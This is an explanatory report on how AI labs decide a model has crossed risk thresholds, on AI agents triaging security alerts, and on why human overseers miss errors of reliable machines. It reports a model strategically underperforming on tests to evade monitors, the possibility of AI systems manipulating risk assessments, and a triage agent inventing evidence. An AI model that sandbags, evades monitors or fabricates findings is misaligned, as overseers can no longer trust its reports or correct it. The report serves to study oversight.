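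The cost rule suggests that laboratories should act on small probabilities. If a needless delay costs $1 billion and a disaster costs $200 billion, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. A SOC can check its probabilities against thousands of alerts a day, but a laboratory releases only a few major models a year and has no catastrophes to count, so nobody can tell whether an estimate of 0.5% should have been 5%. The calculation is a good reason to act under doubt, but it doesn't give a precise cutoff.

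### Deciding that a model has crossed the line

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is an example of such a decision. Under the company's framework, automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. The internal advisory group then considers all the evidence and can ask experts for deeper studies.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Doubt was therefore enough to trigger a response, as it should be under the cost rule.

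On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reached the firmer conclusion that the model was Critical and that its new safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI released it two days later. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

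The framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes keeping the company's largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs continued under new controls. OpenAI was thus largely free to judge how much work had to stop.

Insiders also make the decision at Anthropic, as described earlier. Google DeepMind requires an internal governance body to approve a documented safety case before the company deploys a model broadly, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

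### Staff opinion and evidence from models

Research ability is harder to test than hacking ability. Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

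A staff survey is one such assessment. Researchers who use a model every day know about failures that benchmarks don't capture, such as losing track of a project's purpose after a week, so their views are useful evidence of its ability. But they are not very independent, because they work for the company that wants to release the model and may own shares in that company. Their answers also depend on how they picture a junior colleague and how much help they imagine giving the model.

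As a model gets better at research, more of the evidence about its dangers may come from the model itself or from closely related models. Anthropic's policy anticipates that, at the automated-research threshold, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments. It recommends very high standards of evidence at that point, because the systems might have manipulated the results.

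Models might also fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could strategically underperform without detection in adversarial tests that pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors. Although this doesn't show that Astra sandbags habitually, it makes a low score weaker evidence than a high one, because a capable model can fail deliberately, while a model that lacks the tested ability can pass only by cheating or luck. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing methods that overcome sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

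### Thresholds that move

Anthropic has revised its thresholds repeatedly since 2023. Its first policy required stronger protections for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024 it turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing, because it no longer thought those abilities warranted the stronger protections. At the same time it added a threshold for AI research, which it split in two in March 2025.

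The largest change came on February 24, 2026, two weeks after the decision on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic replaced the two research thresholds with a single one, which a model would meet if it could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one year. This was roughly the higher of the two old thresholds, so matching an entry-level researcher no longer counted as crossing a threshold. The company also stopped implying that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low, although it could still choose to pause.

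According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or a pause. GovAI's analysts were at first rather negative about the policy change but came to view it more favorably, partly because existing protections stayed in place and Anthropic promised regular risk reports. They still worried that Anthropic would largely be assessing its own work.

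The incentive problem has no easy solution. If crossing a threshold has expensive consequences, a company will be tempted to interpret the evidence as showing that it hasn't been crossed. Reducing the consequences makes it easier for the company to be honest, but the threshold then protects people less.

Later revisions were narrower. In April Anthropic clarified that "doubling" referred to the speed of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. In July it decided that steady progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy's changelog that this has "proven difficult to operationalize." Some of these changes probably improved the definition, but outsiders have more reason to trust a revision made when no model is near the threshold than one made just after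 a model has come close to it.

### Companies, regulators or automatic rules

Companies have the best access to the evidence and can act quickly. OpenAI published its August warning the day after reaching its conclusion, and Anthropic changed the wording of its thresholds in April, May and July of 2026, a pace a legislature could hardly match.

The main argument against leaving the choice to companies follows from the cost rule. A developer bears most of the cost of a delay but only part of the cost of a disaster. In the earlier example, if the company would lose at most $10 billion of the $200 billion, its break-even point rises from 0.5% to about 9%. Even an honest company that counted only its own losses would therefore accept too much risk to everyone else.

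Regulators can take those other losses into account and bind all competitors at once, which weakens the argument that a careful company would only fall behind. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are adequate. GovAI replies that a company that holds this view should campaign harder for regulation. A regulator would still depend on the companies for much of its evidence, and would need staff who can recognize a weak test.

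California's SB 53 lets large developers set their own capability thresholds but requires them to publish how they define and assess them. The law does set its own minimum for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's framework starts at a much higher level of harm.

When a fixed rule takes effect automatically, nobody can argue it away under pressure. OpenAI has adopted something close to this for its most serious monitoring alerts, although people still have to carry out the rule. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The default is therefore to stop, whereas at the sixth level of automation described earlier, the computer goes ahead if nobody objects.

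A fixed rule for dangerous capabilities is only as good as the test behind it. Anthropic gave up predefined tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or be far too cautious. Astra's perfect score would have triggered almost any rule, but OpenAI itself doubted what the score meant. Automatic rules could sensibly trigger steps that people can reverse, such as a deeper investigation or a temporary hold on release. Public authorities could set the acceptable level of risk, and companies could supply the measurements. The hold would stay in place until someone independent of the developer had checked those measurements.

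### Learning the costs from past choices

Software could try to infer the costs from past behavior, much as it might infer a company's ranking of its assets. If t is the lowest probability at which a team responds, rearranging the formula gives the ratio of the cost of a missed attack to the cost of a false alarm as (1 − t) / t. Analysts who respond to everything above 2% are behaving as though a missed attack costs 49 times as much as a false alarm.

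This method gives a badly wrong answer for the team that can read only 200 alerts. The team's working threshold was 0.5%, which implies that a missed intrusion costs 199 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $50, an agent would conclude that the company puts the cost of a missed intrusion at about $10,000, when the true figure in the example is $500,000. The agent would have mistaken a staffing limit for the company's preference. If the company then used that estimate to decide how many analysts it needed, the existing shortage would appear justified.

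A better agent would know about the limit and conclude only that the ratio is at least 199 to one. To learn more, it could study where analysts choose to stop on quiet days, when they have time to read further down the list. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alerts, skim by severity and rely too heavily on their tools' scores. These habits could persist on quiet days and mislead the agent, because they are weak evidence of what the company thinks an intrusion would cost.

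Past choices also reflect the losses that decision-makers noticed. If earlier breaches harmed customers and the company never counted that harm, an agent trained on the company's decisions would leave it out too. Laboratories have also made very few such decisions. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and one release is too little to learn from, particularly when nobody yet knows whether releasing it was the right choice.

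## Triage and investigation in security operations centers

When a detection rule produces an alert, someone has to find out what it means, mostly by looking things up. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked regular shifts as Tier 1 analysts. They spent much of each shift copying values from one browser tab, pasting them into another and waiting, and only a small part of it deciding whether an alert was a real intrusion. The researchers therefore built an AI agent to look things up and left the decision to the analysts.

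### How an agent investigates an alert

Suppose a rule produces an alert because a device on the campus network contacted an outside address associated with malicious software. An analyst gives the agent the ticket number, and the agent goes through roughly these steps:

1. It retrieves the ticket, which contains the outside address, the time and the name of the rule.
2. It looks up the outside address in reputation services, which collect reports of malicious activity.
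3. It searches the SOC's central logs around that time to find which internal address made the connection.
4. It finds out which device was using the internal address. Networks lend addresses to devices for limited periods, so the agent has to check the lease records for the right moment. A search for the wrong hour could point to somebody else's laptop.
5. It looks up the device's owner in the university's register.
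6. It drafts a report with the evidence, a verdict and a recommended action.

Each search depends on the previous result, so a fixed script would often get stuck. The agent instead alternates between working out what information is still missing and calling a tool to get it, a design called ReAct.

The agent could choose only from a fixed list of read-only tools, so a bad run could waste an investigation but couldn't disconnect a student or delete a log. The language models ran on a computer inside the SOC, which kept names and internal addresses from leaving the university.

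### What the analysts kept

For the last four months, the researchers offered the agent to analysts the SOC's managers considered experienced. Six of them used it on 108 tickets, and three of the six accounted for 100 of those. The researchers then compared each of the agent's drafts with the report the analyst filed.

Analysts kept at least part of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%). They filed the same verdict on 72 (67%) and kept the recommended action on 74 (69%). On the other 34, they deleted the proposed action and recommended doing nothing, but usually kept the rest of the draft, including the agent's evidence.

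The 91% figure includes tickets where the analyst rewrote most of the text. Analysts used the draft word for word on 35 tickets and wrote their own report on 10. An automated comparison of the wording in drafts and final reports gave a median similarity of 96.7%, but even reports that analysts wrote from scratch scored about 50%, because they mentioned the same addresses and devices as the drafts.

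The published counts make it possible to work out how the verdicts changed:

| Agent's draft verdict | Analyst filed "benign" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to a less serious one. They left all 38 benign verdicts unchanged, so if the agent wrongly dismissed an attack in any of those tickets, the analysts didn't catch it.

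Of the 26 uncertain verdicts that analysts changed to benign, 15 came from a single detection signature, which matched the default domain names of Cloudflare tunnels. These tunnels make a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that such tunnels are ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices, though one might be alarming in a bank. The agent's tools could not provide this information, so Banstola and colleagues attribute the uncertain verdicts to a missing base rate rather than bad reasoning.

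Some of the other failures were plain mistakes. One alert linked to background reading about a known password-stealing program. The agent reported that the program had been found on the computer under investigation, although its own search of that computer had found no evidence of it. In another draft, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst had to ask where the address came from to discover that the agent had made it up.

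### An overruled agent may still be right

None of these figures measures accuracy. The analysts saw the agent's draft before they decided, so their agreement wasn't independent confirmation, and nobody reinvestigated the tickets where they disagreed with the agent to find out who was right.

In four of the seven cases that the agent's draft labeled "malicious" and the analyst filed as "benign", the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched a signature for controlling infected machines. The traffic came from large cloud providers, and reputation services had not flagged the addresses. The agent gave more weight to the signature than the analysts did, and they gave more to the block. Both could be right, because a blocked attack is still an attack even if it needs no response. Whether these cases count as errors depends on whether "benign" means that nobody attacked or that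 no harm followed.

The 15 tunnel alerts are less ambiguous, and the analysts were probably right to close most of them. But an intruder on a campus might choose a tunnel because students use them too. If one of the 15 tunnels had belonged to an intruder, the study would still have recorded the closure as an experienced analyst correcting an overcautious agent.

As a next step, the researchers suggest having other analysts investigate the same tickets without seeing either verdict, which would be a better test. The SOC could also stage harmless attacks so that it would know the right answer for some alerts. Even then, the results might not apply elsewhere, because the study covered one university, analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, and the researchers kept changing the agent while people were using it.

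### Why screenshots changed adoption

At first, analysts hardly used the agent. It reported its search results as text, and although the text was correct, one analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then had the software open the web page behind each search and attach a screenshot to the draft.

Analysts used the agent on about 1% of the SOC's tickets in the four weeks before the change, and on 48% in the last four weeks for which the researchers give figures. They kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the 105 tickets that followed the change. The researchers attribute this to the source of the screenshots. A language model can invent a sentence about a search result, but this model could produce only text, so the screenshots had to come from the page itself.

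A rough calculation shows why easy checking matters so much. Using a draft saves time only if

time to check the draft + (share of drafts rejected × time to do the ticket by hand) < time to do the ticket by hand

Suppose a ticket takes 15 minutes by hand, and the analyst rejects one in five of the agent's drafts and redoes those tickets by hand. If checking a draft takes 5 minutes, the average ticket takes 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 8 minutes. If the analyst has to repeat most of the searches and checking takes 12 minutes, the average is 15 minutes, so the agent saves no time even though the analyst accepts four out of five drafts.

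The new screenshot feature may also have helped by saving analysts work, since they already attached screenshots to their own reports. Only three tickets in the study came before the feature was added, which is too few to separate the two explanations. A later revision of the report's layout may also have contributed to the rise.

A screenshot proves what a page contained, but not that the page was relevant. The agent that misreported the password-stealing software had looked it up in a real database, and a screenshot of that entry would have been genuine. To catch the mistake, the analyst had to notice that nothing connected the entry to the computer. An easily checked draft therefore protects against invented evidence better than against bad inferences from real evidence.

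### Does it save time?

The university study suggests that the agent saves time, but the comparison is weak. The SOC had no record of how long tickets took without the agent, so the researchers asked the analysts to estimate it beforehand. One analyst estimated 10 to 20 minutes and closed tickets with the agent in a median of 9.9 minutes. Another estimated about 15 minutes and had a median of 7.6. The third estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, and had a median of 20.6. This analyst later said that the agent saved 10 minutes per ticket, which is impossible for routine tickets if they took only 8 minutes without it. The measured times also include interruptions, so the real savings could be larger than the comparison suggests. The researchers' overall estimate of 30–50% time savings depends heavily on the analysts' memories.

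Controlled experiments avoid that problem, but the available ones tested people or tasks that differ from those in a working SOC. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people to check emails for phishing and 24 people to check samples of network traffic for intrusions. With help from a language model, the email group raised fewer false alarms and the traffic group missed fewer intrusions. However, nobody in the traffic group was a professional analyst. Each person in that group judged only four samples, always the first two without the model, so practice could explain some of the improvement. People also tended to accept the model's confident answers even when they were wrong, which added errors.

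A study of incident summaries by Kramer and colleagues (2025) was closer to real work, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to Banstola and colleagues, the summaries that models wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and models worked together, the analysts needed less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the models' difficulties partly to a lack of structured reasoning and tools, which newer agents have. The finding may therefore apply more to unaided models than to the agents that SOCs now use.

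Ndichu and colleagues found that few of the 87 core studies they reviewed had evidence from working SOCs. They list a randomized trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot separately from the peer-reviewed field studies, in a category for evidence from vendors and preprints. A randomized design addresses some of the weaknesses of the university study, but a company testing its own product has an interest in favorable results and still chooses the tasks and the measure of success.

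Practitioners' reports vary widely. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security operations. One poster claimed that a model had cut average triage time from about 45 minutes to less than two. Another complained that their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as handling incidents. The posters were anonymous and the researchers couldn't check either account, but both could be true of different security operations centers.

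### What practitioners delegate

Analysts at first used language models mostly for smaller jobs than triage. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over the 10 months to March 2024. In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about computer commands, typically what a command did. In another 22%, they asked the model to write or improve text. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%.

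Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts preferred evidence to recommendations and wanted to keep the decision for themselves. A simpler explanation for much of this is that the model had no access to the SOC's systems, and company rules prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain an unfamiliar command but couldn't find out who had run it or whether that person's job required it, so analysts had little reason to ask it for a verdict. The university's agent could search the logs, and analysts there filed its verdict on two thirds of their tickets. Singh and colleagues also didn't measure whether GPT-4 made analysts faster or more accurate.

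The Reddit posts show a similar gap between what people discuss and what they do. Of the posts that described a use for the models, 43% concerned triage and incident response. Among posts about uses people had already adopted, the figure was 18%, behind writing scripts and queries (28%) and reporting (26%). Only five posts described systems that handled whole classes of routine work by themselves. Reliability was the main complaint, and 55 of the 58 posts that gave an opinion on it were negative. People who post on Reddit may be keener on new technology than their colleagues, so use in the average SOC could be lower still.

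Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for reports and for summarizing threat news, and a majority wanted help with triage rather than full automation. But one security chief, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a model to sort "impossible traveler" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The alert about the accountant's login could easily be one of these. Security chiefs in the study argued that they had to automate because there were so many alerts.

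Many participants blamed their own organizations for the models' mistakes. About half said that poor answers came from missing context. One SOC manager, for example, described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because it didn't know the organization's routines. As the researchers acknowledge, the participants were experts in security rather than language models, so they may have misjudged some of the causes.

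### Benchmarks with known answers

Benchmarks can measure what the field studies can't, because their designers know which alerts came from an attack. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through working SOC software. They gave agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack, and each agent had to decide what to search for. Some other benchmarks supply the relevant evidence, which removes much of the difficulty.

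The researchers tested five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Current models are much stronger, so those error rates are probably out of date, but how the agents failed is still worth knowing.

The agents handled empty searches poorly. The ReAct agent, which had the same basic design as the university's, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result can mean nothing happened, but it can also mean the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. A SOC can guard against this by requiring positive evidence of a harmless explanation before an agent closes an alert.

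Asking an agent to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate. One design changed 157 verdicts during its review, correcting 25 mistakes but making 132 correct verdicts wrong. Having a differently designed agent investigate the same alerts was more useful. The best of the five designs missed 91 attack alerts, and at least one of the other four caught 65 of those, even though all five used the same model. If the SOC had escalated every alert that any design flagged, it would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, with 143 false alarms. Two checkers built on the same model can therefore miss different attacks if they look for different evidence.

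Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent investigates and commits to a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than the earlier designs did. AIDA missed only 3.1% of attack alerts, passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and cost about 11 cents an alert.

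The debate between agents may not have been the main cause of the improvement. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone caught 92.6% of the attack alerts, the same as the full team. On the full set, the third agent overturned 31 verdicts, all of them false alarms. So the extra agents mostly prevented unnecessary work, while the reduction in missed attacks seems to have come from how the investigating agent gathered and recorded evidence.

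The benchmark also has a shortcut. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts from stages other than the web-server probing, including one of the two in which the intruder gained higher privileges. It did better on a second recorded network with more varied attacks, where it missed one of 20 attack alerts.

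The filter works because of how often each rule fires for harmless reasons on this network. It should not be installed elsewhere, since on many networks broken links cause the same errors all day. The university's agent lacked this kind of local information when it hesitated over the tunnels.

### Can local knowledge be written down?

An agent could be given some of the local knowledge that people often cite as the reason analysts must do the triage. For example, somebody could add a sentence to its instructions saying that students run tunnels. The agent might also calculate the base rate itself by counting how analysts closed earlier alerts from the same signature.

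The base rate has to be specific enough. A standard way to combine it with the evidence in a particular case is

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is in an attack

Suppose a tunnel opening at four in the morning is five times more likely with an intruder than with a legitimate user. If the odds of an attack on the student network were 1 to 2,000 beforehand, the tunnel raises them to 1 to 400, or about a 0.25% chance. On a payroll server where the odds were 1 to 20, it raises them to 1 to 4, a 20% chance. A note that says "tunnels are normal here" would therefore be right for the student network but dangerous if applied to the payroll server.

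An agent that learns from old tickets will also learn the analysts' mistakes. The SOC can reduce this risk by investigating a random sample of closed tickets in depth.

As with Replit's coding agent, a written rule doesn't guarantee the right behavior. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) had models from two providers draft response plans for 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. Adding the same policy text to the instructions moved the two providers' results in opposite directions. A conventional program that checked the plans against the rules was more dependable. It removed 466 actions that broke the approval rules, without reducing how many of the analysts' own planned steps the plans covered. When local knowledge takes the form of a firm rule, putting it in ordinary software may be safer than putting it in a prompt.

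Other local knowledge is easy to record but doesn't stay true. The backup moves from midnight to three, a contractor's access ends, or the accountant goes on holiday. Notes about these things become misleading unless somebody updates them, so the agent should check a live source, such as the backup system's schedule or the staff calendar. Tsegai and colleagues suggest connecting their system to records of account roles, approved maintenance and what each machine is for. This may be difficult. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed described security products that don't work together and data that models can't reach. Almost all of them mentioned having a model retrieve internal documents before it answers, but only one reported using this.

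The hardest facts to establish are those nobody recorded. Suppose a manager asks a technician in the corridor to copy a large folder to an outside company before a meeting. The transfer triggers an alert that looks like theft, and no document explains it. A human analyst doesn't know the explanation either and has to phone someone. The human advantage is knowing whom to call and getting an honest answer. An agent could send the question, but it would need to choose the channel carefully. If an intruder controls the technician's email, a message asking whether the technician copied the folder may reach the intruder, who will answer yes. Calling the number in the technician's personnel file is a better check, whether a person or an agent makes the call.

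Written local knowledge is also useful to attackers. Banstola and colleagues didn't publish their agent's instructions because these would reveal which sources the SOC consults, when it drops an investigation and the limits of its detection. Knowledge that analysts keep only in their heads is harder to steal, but the SOC loses it when they leave. At the university, most analysts were students who stayed for one or two years, so the SOC had good reason to write down what they knew long before it had an agent.

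Local knowledge therefore becomes a weaker reason to keep triage human as organizations connect more of their records, though somebody still has to notice when a note has become wrong. Analysts have traditionally learned to do this by working through routine alerts, and many of the posters whom Nath and colleagues studied expect models to take over those entry-level jobs. SOCs would still need experienced people to review the models' work. They could train new analysts for this role by having them investigate a random sample of tickets without seeing the agent's draft. Comparing the analysts' verdicts with the agent's would also give the SOC an independent check, which the university study lacked.

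## Why people miss the errors of reliable machines

As agents take over triage, an analyst may spend much of the day checking alerts that an agent has already closed. If she reviews 100 a day and the agent wrongly closes one in 10,000, she will see a mistake about once every 100 working days, and it will probably look much like the thousands of correct closures before it.

Psychologists have studied similar oversight work for decades, mostly in aviation and industrial plants. They describe several ways people miss a machine's errors, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

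### Four ways to miss an error

The simplest reason is that attention fades. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on earlier experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Plants sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

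People who aren't tired also miss rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, partly because they had learned to give up sooner. The figures would differ for an analyst reading logs, but she also has to decide when to stop looking, and months of finding nothing would teach her to stop early.

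People tend to neglect checking a machine that is usually reliable. This automation complacency can set in even at the start of a shift, especially if the analyst has other work to do. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. For example, an analyst might accept an agent's summary that attributes a file transfer to scheduled maintenance, even though the log underneath shows a different server. Automation bias can also make people overlook a problem because the machine didn't warn them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites flight-simulator studies in which error rates were around 55% even though the information needed to catch the error was available.

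A company could use its own records to partly distinguish these problems. If the analyst misses more errors late in a shift, her attention is probably fading. If she never opens the log, she may be complacent. If she opens it, reads the contradiction and still agrees with the agent, automation bias is more likely.

### The flight-simulator experiments

The founding experiments on complacency used a simple flight simulation. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adult volunteers steer with a joystick and manage fuel while software monitored four gauges. The software corrected the faults it detected, and the volunteers had to catch the rest. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults.

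For some of the volunteers, the software's reliability stayed constant: it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of this group and 9 of 16 for the other half. For the remaining volunteers, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After the fourth block, the people with the alternating software were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the people with constant software still caught few. In the last 20 minutes, the software stopped working. The constant group then improved but never matched the alternating group.

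The journal version, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), reported on 40 people. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. So the volunteers could spot the faults, but in the main experiment they were attending to the joystick and the fuel.

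More surprisingly, in the 1992 experiment, people whose software always missed 7 of 16 faults were no more watchful than people whose software always missed 2. Steady performance seems to have made people complacent even when it was poor. With so few volunteers, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

The results apply only loosely to a SOC. Even the better software missed one fault in eight, which would be a very poor record for a current agent, and a gauge outside its range is easier to recognize than a badly reasoned decision to close an alert. But complacency appeared when participants had other work competing for their attention, as analysts normally do.

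### Experience and training offer limited protection

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't overcome complacency, and neither training, instructions nor teamwork prevented automation bias.

"Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation" (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) argues that attention is central to both complacency, where people monitor a machine too little, and automation bias, where they follow its wrong advice. This may explain why telling people to be careful achieves so little. Someone with several jobs has to neglect something, and it is reasonable to neglect checking a machine that has been right 10,000 times. Experience may not prevent this, because an experienced analyst has seen more of those correct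 results than a beginner has.

In a more recent review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) found that automation bias varies with expertise, knowledge of AI and the difficulty of checking. Explanations from the AI didn't reliably help, and overly technical or misleading ones could strengthen misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced professionals.

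A trial with doctors suggests that training in AI isn't enough to stop people from missing a model's errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with a language model's suggestions. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. The training may still have reduced the damage, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Because half of the suggestions shown to the first group were wrong, the trial measured how people respond to bad advice rather than how they behave after months of good advice.

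### Does accountability keep people alert?

Managers may hope that people will check properly if they have to answer for the result. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz) tested this in six experiments with 1,370 participants. In the first, participants imagined working for a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written social media posts. Two of the posts contradicted the client's instructions, for example by claiming that a shop was open around the clock. The researchers told some participants to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, and told the others that a basic check was enough.

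People who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency, and those with higher scores were more likely to accept the false posts. The pattern held in a second experiment with 160 retail workers, in which years of experience made no significant difference. In another experiment, the link between low accountability and complacency was clear only when the task was complicated and participants imagined being busy, conditions that seem much like those of a shift in a SOC.

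The evidence that accountability prevents errors is weaker than it first appears. In both of those experiments, feeling accountable had no significant direct effect on whether people accepted false output, only an indirect one through the complacency score. The analyses also appear to use how accountable people felt rather than which instructions they received. If so, the random assignment doesn't rule out that conscientious people both felt more accountable and checked more. Both experiments also used short scenarios, so they couldn't show how accountability affects people after a machine has been right for months.

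In the last experiment, complacent people were more inclined to use a faulty letter when the company judged them on following procedure, but not when it judged them on results. This is probably because someone can complete every step of a procedure without thinking about the content. If this holds for security work, requiring an analyst to tick "log reviewed" would do little to counter complacency. But judging her on results is difficult when a mistake occurs once in 100 days and may stay hidden for longer.

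### What it costs to make checking worthwhile

Economists can explain some of this neglect without assuming that people's attention fails. Checking takes effort, and when the machine is nearly always right, the checker nearly always gains nothing from that effort.

Suppose a careful check costs the analyst an amount of effort that she values at c and always reveals a mistake if there is one. The agent makes a mistake with probability e, and the company pays her a reward R for each one she catches. A check then earns her e × R on average, so it is worth her while only if

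e × R ≥ c, which means R ≥ c / e

If c is $5, the reward has to be at least $500 for an agent that errs once in 100 closures, and at least $50,000 for a better agent that errs once in 10,000.

The company still has good reason to want the checks. If a missed intrusion costs it $500,000, each check saves $50 on average, ten times what the effort is worth to the analyst.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. A summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways a rational manager might respond: delay adopting better AI, stop using human checkers and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

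The reward formula alone doesn't make oversight more expensive, though. The company pays the $50,000 only once in 10,000 checks, which comes to $5 a check, the same as before. The paradox depends on paying people differently. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) treats Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of its own result, in which pay depends on whether the final answer is correct.

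Under that arrangement, an analyst who never checks is still paid for nearly every closure, because the agent was right. If w is the pay for a correct closure, she earns w − c by checking and w × (1 − e) on average by not checking, so checking is better for her only if w is at least c / e. This minimum is the same as for the reward, but the company now pays that amount on nearly every closure, so the cost rises from about $500 per closure to about $50,000.

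A reward for each catch avoids this explosion, but the company has to know which closures were wrong, and the analyst is often its only source. She would wait 100 working days on average between payments, and most people would demand more than $50,000 to accept that uncertainty. She would also have a strong incentive to report harmless events as attacks. The threat of dismissal has a similar weakness, because an analyst who approved everything would last 100 days on average before a mistake could expose her.

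Yin and colleagues also proved that under any scheme based only on accuracy, expected pay has to grow without limit as errors become rarer. For people who don't mind risk, the minimum expected pay grows with the logarithm of 1/e, where e is the error rate, so making errors a hundred times rarer, from one in 100 to one in 10,000, would only double it. The proof doesn't show that any scheme achieves this minimum.

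Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly this way. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters each evaluated 44 job applications. According to that account, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none.

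The flight simulator results fit the theory less well. People whose software missed 7 of 16 faults had much more to gain from checking than people whose software missed 2, yet both groups were equally inattentive. Agarwal and colleagues also found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. So higher pay would probably reduce deliberate neglect, but it won't necessarily make people notice more or weigh the machine's advice correctly.

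### Skills that fade and skills that never form

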